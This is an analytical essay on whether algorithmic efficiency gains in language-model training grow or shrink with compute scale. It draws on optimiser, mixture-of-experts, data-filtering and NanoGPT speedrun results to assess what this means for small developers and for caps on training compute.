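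Fitting a separate scaling law to each optimiser may not settle this. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) did so for models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The fits gave a loss floor of 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, though the floor should depend on the text, not the optimiser. Muon's exponents were also lower. Taken literally, the fits imply that Muon would improve more slowly than AdamW but eventually reach a lower loss. More likely, they could not separate the exponents from the other coefficients, which changed a lot when Volkova and colleagues left out single runs.

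They recommend giving every optimiser the same exponents and fitting only two multipliers, one for effective model size and one for effective text. This makes the fits much more stable, but it also forces each optimiser's compute-equivalent gain to be the same at every scale, as in Ho and colleagues' formula for progress over time. The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters came from fitting each optimiser separately, so it is probably fragile too.

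Larger experiments have so far gone against that prediction. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP beat AdamW on an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and on mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token. Training 8 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, eight times as much as the 7-billion-parameter case that Wen and colleagues projected. But it also uses about six times the usual amount of text per parameter, which favoured the newer optimisers in their experiments.

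The new optimisers also tolerate larger batches, which means more text is processed between updates. Khona and colleagues found that these optimisers stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let more GPUs work on each step, so this benefit matters mainly to developers with very large clusters.

Saving FLOPs or training text may not save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 paired comparisons on small models given equal data. But on the language models, AdamW was ahead for a given training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found much the same for image-generating models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the intermediate losses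 in less time. Wen and colleagues report that efficient code can bring the extra computation per step below 10 per cent, so much of the extra time may be avoidable.

Most of these results are consistent with Muon having a gain of 1.1 to 1.6 times over well-tuned AdamW. It is still unclear whether this gain declines slowly with model size, but there is little sign that it grows the way the Transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to.

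### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters without using many more FLOPs per token.

Gundlach and colleagues assigned this design a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought argues that this is too low, citing papers that report gains of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOPs and 7-fold at 10^22. These two figures come from different teams, each of which found that the gain rises with compute, so the difference between them does not show that it falls.

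Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models whose expert layers held 64 times as many parameters as each token used. They estimated a 20-fold efficiency gain at 10^20 FLOPs and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula for the gain. In their formula, the gain for a model that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts grows roughly as C^0.10, where C is training compute.

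The table below compares the two at the same budgets, using their published coefficients.

| Expert model's budget in FLOPs | Gain, Krajewski and colleagues | Gain, Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 19 | 4.9 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 21 | 6.9 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 28 | 17 |

At the largest budget, the calculation for Krajewski and colleagues gives 28, while they report more than 40. Rounding in the published exponents could account for most of the difference. The last row is also extrapolated far beyond their largest runs, which used less than 10^20 FLOPs. Their fitted loss floor is only 0.47, compared with 1.68 to 2.01 in the fits that Gundlach and colleagues surveyed. Different ways of splitting text into tokens make these floors hard to compare, but a floor that is too low would make distant predictions unreliable.

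The teams' estimates of the gain differ by a factor of about five at the smallest budget. Tian and colleagues suggest this is partly because Krajewski and colleagues used sparser models, with 1/64 of the experts active instead of 1/32. But in Tian's formula, halving the active share raises the gain at 10^20 FLOPs only from about 4.5 to 5.5, so if the formula is right, sparsity can't be the main reason.

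Tuning is a more plausible explanation. Tian and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each compute budget, and they say that Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. They found that at large budgets, expert models work better with larger batches than ordinary models do, so shared settings can favour one design. The teams also defined expert size differently. Tian and colleagues found that performance peaks at a certain expert size and worsens below it, whereas Krajewski and colleagues' formula predicts that performance keeps improving as experts shrink, if the extra computation needed for routing is ignored.

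That extra computation helps explain why the gain grows. In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, the router's share of the computation is roughly proportional to the number of experts divided by the network's width. With 1,024 experts, and assuming similar work per parameter, the router adds about a third to the computation of a network 256 units wide but only 2 per cent to that of one 4,096 units wide. Larger models can therefore use finer divisions. In the paper's calculations, the best design splits each ordinary-sized expert into 8 parts at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and 64 parts at 6 × 10^24.

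In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues had concluded instead that the advantage of expert models shrinks and eventually disappears as models grow. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so the larger models were less fully trained. This hurts expert models more because they need more text to perform well. When the later teams increased the amount of text along with model size, the advantage grew.

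Tian and colleagues tested their estimate at larger scale by training an expert model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the expert model averaged slightly higher on benchmarks (45.5 versus 44.0). This supports a roughly sevenfold gain near 10^22 FLOPs. But we can't tell from one pair of models how the gain changes with compute, and both were trained on far more text per parameter than is optimal, especially the expert model.

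There is also a theoretical case for a more constant gain, since *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents. But the experiments give good reason to replace the flat twofold estimate. Using 7 instead in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction would raise their total from 3,360 to about 12,000 if the gains multiply, though that is too high for 2023 because finely divided expert models only became common later.

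### Better text at small scale

Developers have also changed the data they train models on. They have collected more web pages, improved the software that extracts text from them, and trained classifiers to select the pages most likely to help. Some people who train models argue that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Their main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs much better than Meta's older Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture. They also point to the large sums that AI companies pay experts to write questions and worked answers.

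That argument rests largely on experience, but it can be tested. If it is right, training old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute should show that the text affects performance more than the design does. An experiment published in September 2026 made this comparison with seven model recipes and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

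At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest training text had a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe had a gain of only 3.7. At about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each text explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so most text improvements helped old and new recipes alike.

However, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the two separate gains, which is 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). Using the newest text and recipe together improved efficiency by 57 per cent a year, or about 15-fold in six years. The two kinds of improvement may partly overlap, or they may depend on scale. The combined model matches a 10^19-FLOP baseline with less than 10^18 FLOPs, and an improvement that helps mostly at larger budgets would contribute little at that scale.

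The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests contain mostly ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. The experiment also left out text written by models or commissioned from experts, and such text is central to the argument about Qwen3.

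### Why the gain from data could fall or rise

The researchers expect data improvements to matter less for larger models. A small model can store little of what it reads, so useless text does it more harm, while a large one may be able to absorb it and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times. Many newer model recipes, by contrast, make large runs more stable, a benefit that small experiments hardly measure.

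Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested part of this directly. They made several filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One standard filter, RefinedWeb, kept 13 per cent of the tokens, and a stricter one, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 per cent. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version.

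The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. A model with 15 million parameters never seemed likely to benefit from most of the text the filters removed, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better without any filter. Repetition helps explain this, because in a run of 10 billion tokens a model reads the RefinedWeb version about 115 times and the full sample about 15 times.

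Larger models could even learn from web pages with their words in random order. Mohri and colleagues added such pages to the original sample, and after about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. The researchers suggest that a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related from a page with the words in the wrong order.

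In these experiments, the compute-equivalent gain from filtering starts above 1 and falls below it as compute increases. Eventually the gain is undefined, because no amount of compute lets a model trained on the filtered sample match the best result from the full one. Filtering stays useful at higher levels of compute when the original pool is larger, because more text remains to train on before repetition becomes a problem.

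Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl that they considered would beat training on the filtered RefinedWeb dataset at about 10^30 FLOPs. They put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time. The projection is uncertain because their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, 15 times the smallest, and they extrapolate by a further factor of 24,000.

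The September 2026 comparison is less likely to show a simple decline, because its oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would train on about 6 billion tokens at 10^19 FLOPs, which OpenWebText can supply. At 10^22 FLOPs, it would train on about 180 billion, which would take about 20 passes through OpenWebText. The newer collections are much larger, so their gain over OpenWebText might grow with compute even while the benefit of choosing better pages shrinks. The trend therefore depends on which collection is used as the reference, just as it depended on the reference in the comparison of the LSTM and the Transformer.

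### Post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. An important recent method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning for a maths or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the model will have at least one correct answer to learn from on about 81 per cent of problems. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it will have one on fewer than 2 per cent, and nearly all the compute goes into failed attempts. A weak model may therefore gain almost nothing from a method that works well on a stronger one.

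Forethought cites this problem as a reason to expect scale dependence. It also reports that small models plateau at much lower performance than larger models that had longer initial training, and that small-scale reinforcement learning doesn't teach a wide enough range of behaviours. It thinks strong scale dependence is likely but calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

Small models reach a lower plateau with reinforcement learning, but they also perform worse without it, so the plateau alone doesn't show that the method saves them less compute. To measure that saving, researchers would have to compare models with and without reinforcement learning at several sizes and find how much more ordinary training each model without it needs to catch up. On hard reasoning problems, the model without it might never catch up at any practical compute budget, which would leave the gain undefined.

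No one has published a clean curve showing how efficiency gains from post-training vary with scale. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning is probably valuable mainly because it helps models with problems unlike those they trained on, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. The results also depend on the pretraining text, the pretraining itself and any intermediate training stage. A researcher comparing two model sizes has to decide which of these to hold fixed and how to divide compute among the stages.

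Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey gives a single estimate of the gain from each post-training technique, so it can't show whether the gain changes with scale. It also came before the recent growth of reinforcement learning on reasoning.

The table gives the direction of each gain as compute grows, with separate judgements of confidence where the evidence for direction and size differs.

| Improvement | Direction | Size of gain | Compute tested | Confidence |
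|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon over well-tuned AdamW | Flat or slowly falling | Mostly 1.1 to 1.6 | About 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs, with some larger tests | Moderate on size, low on direction |
| Mixture-of-experts over ordinary Transformers | Rising | 3 to 16 at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, 7 to 21 near 10^22 | Mostly up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, with one pair of models near 10^22 | High on direction, low on size |
| Filtering a fixed pool of web text | Falling | Above 1 at first, then below 1 | Small pools of up to 10 billion tokens | High for small pools, low for the 10^30 projection |
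| 2025 text over 2019 text | Unclear | 12 at 10^19 FLOPs | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs | Moderate on size, low on direction |
| 2025 model recipe over 2019 recipe | Probably rising | 3.7 at 10^19 FLOPs | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs | Moderate on size, low on direction |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Probably rising | Unknown | No published curve | Low |

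## What concentrated effort achieves at a fixed small scale

The training experiments don't measure how much effort had gone into improving each method at each scale, so a poor result at a small scale could come from a lack of effort. Contests with a fixed task and fixed hardware help address this because people keep looking for improvements while the scale stays the same.

### Three explanations for uneven gains

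Researchers may have neglected some scales and missed easy improvements there. If so, people who turn to a neglected scale should make large gains quickly and with little effort, and then find that each further gain takes more work. Many of those gains should also shrink in models of other sizes. Christiano suspected something similar about chess engines, which he thought were suited to the machines their programmers had.

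Another explanation is that some algorithms inherently scale better, as the Transformer seems to do compared with the LSTM. If so, extra effort at small scale should achieve little, because the most valuable algorithms show most of their advantage only at large scale.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a third explanation in 2013. He asked why algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware, even though large companies make chips and small groups of specialists write algorithms. He suggested that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but researchers can't explore many of them until computers are fast enough. Part of his evidence that the two rates match was the 43,000-fold speed-up on a single planning problem, so the match is less certain than it looked.

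Hanson also predicted that algorithms that work through their steps one at a time would improve more slowly, because single processors were no longer getting faster as quickly as before. Parallel algorithms would keep up their old pace, because parallel hardware was still improving. Discoveries in the textbook record did slow down, but that began after the 1970s, decades before processor speeds levelled off, so it is poor support for Hanson's prediction.

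Hanson's argument is about change over time. Applied to scale, it implies that progress should be fastest at small budgets, where researchers can run many experiments. He later added that people may already know better algorithms whose overhead is too high for small machines. This is the crossover problem from matrix multiplication, and it belongs with the second explanation.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

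In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, in 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenges people to reach the same loss faster on the same hardware. The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out pages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8 per cent (geometric mean).

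Contestants may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the stream of training text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

The record fell below three minutes in January 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it stayed near three minutes until July and then fell by another fifth. In March 2026 it was about 86 seconds. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as Karpathy's run (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026).

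The table lists the changes that saved the largest share of the time.

| Change | Date | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate, rotary encoding | June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 |
| Muon | October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 |
| QK-norm, a new activation function and other design changes | October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 |
| Extra connections between layers, a cap on output scores | November 2024 | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.32 |
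| FlexAttention with much longer contexts | November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.43 |
| Sampled softmax, a large n-gram table and other changes | 2026 | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69 |
| N-gram hints | October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95 |

QK-norm rescales the numbers that the attention mechanism compares, and FlexAttention is a software tool for running unusual attention patterns efficiently. Most other records since January 2025 saved less than 3 per cent.

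Small changes made training another 2.7 times as fast between mid-2025 and the two large jumps of 2026, although the contest might have seemed to be at its limit in the first half of 2025.

### Known ideas first, new ones later

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where their main idea came from (METR, 2026). Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented gave 1.6-fold. Together these multiply to roughly the whole 31-fold gain to March 2026. On a logarithmic scale, invented ideas account for about a seventh of that gain.

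Large gains were available at this scale, as the neglect explanation predicts, but most of them came from applying what other people had already found. Karpathy's 45-minute baseline copied a 2019 design, so anyone already using rotary encoding and a well-chosen learning rate in 2024 was closer to the record than that baseline was.

Only one of the contest's first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later records. Some of the new ideas were far from obvious, such as a table that adds stored information about each pair of neighbouring tokens to every layer.

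In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that the progress took about 1,650 hours of labour up to April 2026, less than one person's working year. Before record 19, a 1 per cent improvement took about $200 of human time, and afterwards it took about $2,500, or 16 hours. The $200 figure is misleadingly low because it leaves out the work of the researchers who first developed the borrowed ideas.

A rise in cost is what one would expect if contestants used up the easy gains first, but then the cost stopped rising. METR uses a standard model of research in which efficiency A grows at the rate

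R·A^(−β),

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies the effort needed for another 1 per cent by 2^β. Between three minutes and a minute and a half, the effort hardly changed, so β was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of hours come largely from an AI model that judged the submitted code, corrected with two contributors' recollections of six records.

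### A sixfold gain after nearly 100 records

Brunborg's record came from giving the model a table of the tokens that most often follow each n-gram (a run of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training data. The model receives these likely next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Processors that were mostly idle during earlier record runs build the table.

The method works because web text repeats itself. Brunborg found passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* in the test text that also appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record-setting model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary repetition, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

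This cuts the time sixfold, but not necessarily the computation, since some of the work has moved from GPUs to ordinary processors. The trained model also needs its table. A larger model can store more of its training data, so the hints may help it less, though a developer could give it a larger table too. METR traces part of an earlier n-gram record to Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which suggests that developers of large models are also interested in lookup tables.

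In February 2026, Steven Byrnes described two views of machine learning research in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In the first, people working on a task soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. In the second, there are still many improvements that would take thousands of person-years to find and would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thought the history of language models supported the first view.

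The speedrun also seemed near its limit until later in 2026, when two records made training ten times as fast. But finding those gains did not take thousands of person-years, and Byrnes makes an exception for approaches that do something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. A model with a reference table might be such an approach.

### FLOPs saved and hardware better used

A shorter training time can come from fewer FLOPs or from more FLOPs per second. Hans Gundlach, who led the LSTM and Transformer experiments, tried to separate the two in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* by having AI models estimate each record's training tokens and FLOPs. Nearly all of the saving up to early 2026 came from using fewer FLOPs, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

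Jordan's figures for the first 21 records allow a rough check. Training text fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while training time fell by a factor of 15. If the computation per token had stayed the same, better use of the hardware would again account for a factor of about 1.1.

This must be a net figure. Spreading Muon's extra work across the GPUs made training 1.16 times as fast, and a newer version of PyTorch gave another 1.09 times, which together already make 1.27. Other changes must have slowed the hardware down, as Muon did at first. Much of the engineering therefore went into recovering speed lost to better algorithms.

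Karpathy's program was also already well optimised. Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the cost of training Karpathy's 2024 version. After accounting for cheaper hardware and fewer FLOPs, Gundlach attributed the remaining factor of a little over two to better use of the hardware. The prices and token counts could easily be wrong by more than that factor. Byrnes points out that such savings are limited because a GPU can't be more than 100 per cent busy. The estimate of 1.1 also predates the largest records of 2026, which relied more on low-precision arithmetic and idle processors, so it probably doesn't apply to them.

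The contest's baseline uses GPT-2's design, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since 2019 and gets 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have improved 6.8-fold between 2019 and 2023, but the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested imply a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't carry over to larger models, that contestants have tuned too closely to the target, and that the earlier experiments missed some innovations. The comparison is rough because nobody ran the contest between 2019 and 2023 and the gain was not spread evenly over the seven years.

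### The same recipe in larger models

If contestants had mainly found tricks specific to 124-million-parameter models, their recipe should lose its advantage in larger ones. Jordan tested this early on by scaling the 18 October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, for $233, while Karpathy's program cost $576, or about 2.5 times as much.

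On the small model, the records at that date were 3.4 to 3.75 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the advantage therefore remained when the model was twelve times as large, although the small-model figure measures the time to reach a loss and the large-model figure measures the cost of reaching a test score. Jordan expects some of the methods, such as the cap on output scores, not to scale.

The contest also has a medium track, with a 350-million-parameter starting model and a target of 2.92. Gundlach found very similar gains on the two tracks, slightly larger for the smaller model. Most of the medium track's gain came from a single step, scaling up the small track's recipe. People had put far less work into the medium size, yet nearly the same methods worked there, which is evidence that gains aren't tied to the exact scale where people look for them.

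Individual tricks have a more mixed record. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested 20 published changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Six seemed to help, two passed a stricter statistical test, and only one still held up at 3 billion. QK-norm, which is part of the speedrun recipe, ranked third at the smaller size and second at the larger. A capped softmax and a method related to the speedrun's value embeddings were indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion. However, the researchers did not retune each method at 3 billion, and poor settings can hide a gain.

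The Muon optimizer has had the most use beyond small-scale training. METR notes that developers used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, though its gain over well-tuned AdamW is modest.

Karpathy's later project, nanochat, uses these ideas in a complete system. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 at about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, and says that many of the recent improvements came from the speedrun. But cheaper hardware and better training text also contributed to the 600-fold saving.

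The reduction in FLOPs is a better estimate of the algorithmic gain. A sample run in the nanochat documentation on Mintlify uses 4.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. If the largest GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, it used about 9 × 10^20. This 21-fold reduction still includes the effect of better training text. The remaining factor of nearly 30 comes from hardware that is cheaper and used more efficiently.

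### Contests on images and tables

Jordan had previously worked on speed records for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and tuned many of Muon's details there. One of these details was the formula for approximating UVᵀ, the matrix of directions that Muon uses in place of the gradient. An exact calculation would bring every singular value to 1. Jordan found that values between about 0.68 and 1.13 worked just as well, which allowed a faster formula. Jordan also found that the calculation could run at low precision. These choices remained useful in language models trained with vastly more compute.

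A newer contest covers models that make predictions from tables of data. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that contestants cut the training time on one GPU from 74.3 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speed-up, while using 22 times fewer synthetic datasets. Training therefore ran about 3.7 times faster per dataset, through smaller models, faster code or both. Quick, large gains seem common when people start competing to improve an unoptimised baseline. We can't tell from these gains alone whether they come from the small scale or the weak starting point.

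### Were experiments or ideas scarce?

The speedrun is also a partial test of Hanson's explanation. A three-minute run on eight H100s costs about $1.40 at the price Gundlach quotes, so contestants can try ideas cheaply. The two contributors METR interviewed had set about 25 records between them and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Extra experiments alone have achieved less. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents working on a version of the contest in which only the optimiser, starting values and training settings may change, and the score is the number of training steps. Over about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the agents lowered the record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

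Further gains were still possible. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 AI models, reports a best result of 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record. The other scores on that page imply a human record of about 2,600 steps. Thousands of experiments had not produced these improvements, so the quality of the ideas must have mattered more than the number of trials.

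This is consistent with Hanson's explanation, which implies that progress should be quick once computers are fast enough to explore most ideas, as they already are in a contest where experiments cost only dollars. It also means that faster computers would probably not speed up this contest much. A shortage of experiments is far more plausible at frontier scale, where a single full test can cost millions of dollars.

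### Small models that learn from larger ones

Outside contests, small models have also become much better for their price. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues that Byrnes cites, estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year. The estimate is based on the cost of running a model of a given quality, after adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. It includes only models with public weights, to limit the effect of competition on prices.

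The evidence that small scales have plenty of room for improvement is weaker than it first appears, because running costs can fall without training costs falling. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network for longer, which may take more training compute.

Byrnes thinks the main cause of the trend is distillation, in which a small model learns from text or answers that a larger one produced. As developers build better large models, they can distil better small ones, which reach a standard that used to require a bigger model. Some of the small model's improvement comes from compute that its developer used on the large one.

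Suppose a small model trained with a teacher needs 10^22 FLOPs to match the performance it would take 10^23 to reach without one, and training the teacher took 10^25. Counting only the small model's training, the gain is 10. If all of the teacher's training is included, the factor falls to about 0.01, which is a loss. If 1,000 students share the teacher equally, the total compute per student is 2 × 10^22 FLOPs and the gain is 5.

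Byrnes offers this as an explanation but did not measure how much of the threefold trend it accounts for. A direct test would track small models trained without text from larger ones. Without such a test, the trend can't show how much small models would have improved if the large ones had never existed. The speedrun avoids this problem because its rules fix the training text.

### Counting research effort at different scales

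Testing whether gains depend on how much attention a scale receives would require knowing how much attention each scale has had. METR's figure of 1,650 hours is a direct estimate of research effort, but only for one contest at one level of compute. It excludes about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over a year that one contributor recalled but did not assign to any record, which would raise the total by nearly a third. It also excludes failed attempts by people who never set a record, although ten of the 38 contributors produced 90 per cent of the speed-up.

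The same count is still needed at a larger scale, along with the gain from each extra hour. If an hour of work achieved much more at the scale that had received less previous effort, from equally well-tuned starting points, that would support the neglect explanation. The medium track is a good place to start because its records are public and the hardware is affordable. However, its first big gain was taken directly from the small track, so a fair count would have to include the hours people spent there.

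## What scale dependence implies for small developers, compute limits and automated research

Forecasts and policy proposals about AI often assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year for all developers. If the saving depends on scale, arguments that use this rate need different numbers, and a few lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Who benefits from a published idea

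Gundlach and colleagues argue that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones have. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise those results as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold. At the smallest budgets, algorithms would have helped less than hardware, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of about 20-fold there and credit Moore's law with 32-fold in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new architectures could widen the gap between large and small developers.

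That conclusion follows only if gains rise with compute and a larger compute saving means a larger advantage. The evidence supports the first premise for the Transformer and for mixture-of-experts models, although the largest figures are extrapolations. The second premise is less clear.

Suppose a small developer with 10^18 FLOPs and a large one with 10^22 both switch from LSTMs to modern Transformers. According to the published fits, the small developer would have needed 91 times as much compute to get the same result from an LSTM, and the large developer 3,200 times as much. The reducible loss falls by 0.64 (26 per cent) for the small developer and by 0.56 (42 per cent) for the large one. The large developer therefore gains more in compute and in proportional loss reduction, but the small one gains slightly more in absolute loss reduction. Which of these matters commercially depends on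 how a model's usefulness changes with its loss, which scaling laws don't describe.

Small developers can also use improvements that don't depend on a large budget. Much of the NanoGPT speedrun's early recipe worked at two quite different model sizes, and filtering web text helps most when compute is scarce. Distillation can help even more. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation requires a trained teacher, so it helps small developers follow the frontier more than it helps them pass it.

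### Caps on training compute

A government could try to keep AI below some level of capability by limiting the compute used in any one training run. If algorithms improve at every scale, the limit becomes less effective each year, because the same compute produces a better model. One such proposal, which Tillman discusses in an essay for Forethought, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match today's 10^26-FLOP runs in a little over four years. The proposal would therefore also restrict algorithmic research, though it describes such restrictions as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

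Tillman argues that the cap would hold better than this, because much of the measured progress came from rising compute. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues reported a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the rising compute frontier and a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10^18 FLOPs. Tillman spreads these gains over 2017 to 2025 and calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the frontier and about every 13 months at fixed compute.

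The table shows how long a cap of 10^24 FLOPs would keep developers from matching today's largest training runs if efficiency at the cap improved at various rates. The fourth row uses results from the experiment that tested old and new model recipes on both old and new training text.

| Basis for the rate | Efficiency doubles every | Time until a run at the cap matches 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
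| Threefold a year | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 21,400-fold, rising frontier | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 155-fold, fixed at 10^18 | 13 months | 7.2 years |
| 15-fold in six years, recipes and text, small scale | 18 months | 10 years |
| 2.6-fold, scale-invariant changes only | 70 months | 39 years |

The last row is so much slower because it leaves out the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The rate also depends on the starting date. Gundlach and colleagues chose an LSTM that would have been available in 2012, so the 155-fold gain can be spread over 13 years instead of eight. Efficiency then doubles every 21 months, which is close to the 1.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small scale.

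However, the argument for caps depends on the slowdown at 10^18 FLOPs being caused by the fixed budget, and it may instead be caused by the budget being so small. If developers had always trained with 10^24 FLOPs, the published fits imply that the Transformer would have brought an efficiency gain of about 19,000 times, compared with 91 times at 10^18. A cap at 10^24 would therefore give little protection against another invention of that kind, and would only stop the advantage of existing inventions from growing. Tillman notes that the doubling time would differ at other fixed budgets, but the difference could be large enough to remove the slowdown.

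The case for caps is stronger if researchers have already made most of the large discoveries that matter at 10^24 FLOPs. The small gain from changes to the Transformer since 2017 suggests they have, while the 12-fold gain from better text and the sixfold jump in the speedrun in October 2026 suggest they have not. The rates in the table exclude post-training, and nobody has measured well how its gains depend on scale. Under a cap on new runs, developers could also still use existing models to train smaller ones.

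Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, adds that researchers under a strict compute cap would probably turn to ideas that need less compute to develop and suit smaller models. The historical rate of efficiency gains at small scale would then underestimate progress under the cap, because it comes from years when most researchers had no cap pushing them to work at that scale.

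### Growing compute while holding back algorithms

Other proposals would instead slow algorithmic progress while letting training compute grow. One example, according to Tillman, is the AI Futures Project's plan *AI 2040*, which would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOPs now to 10^32 in 2035. Tillman expects this approach to work less well than people have assumed.

A scale-dependent idea becomes easier to notice as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at current budgets, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient. A researcher would hardly need good judgement to see that it was better. Delaying such an idea for a few years could also make its eventual effect larger, since an algorithm with a gain of 3 today might have a gain of 100 when applied to a much bigger run.

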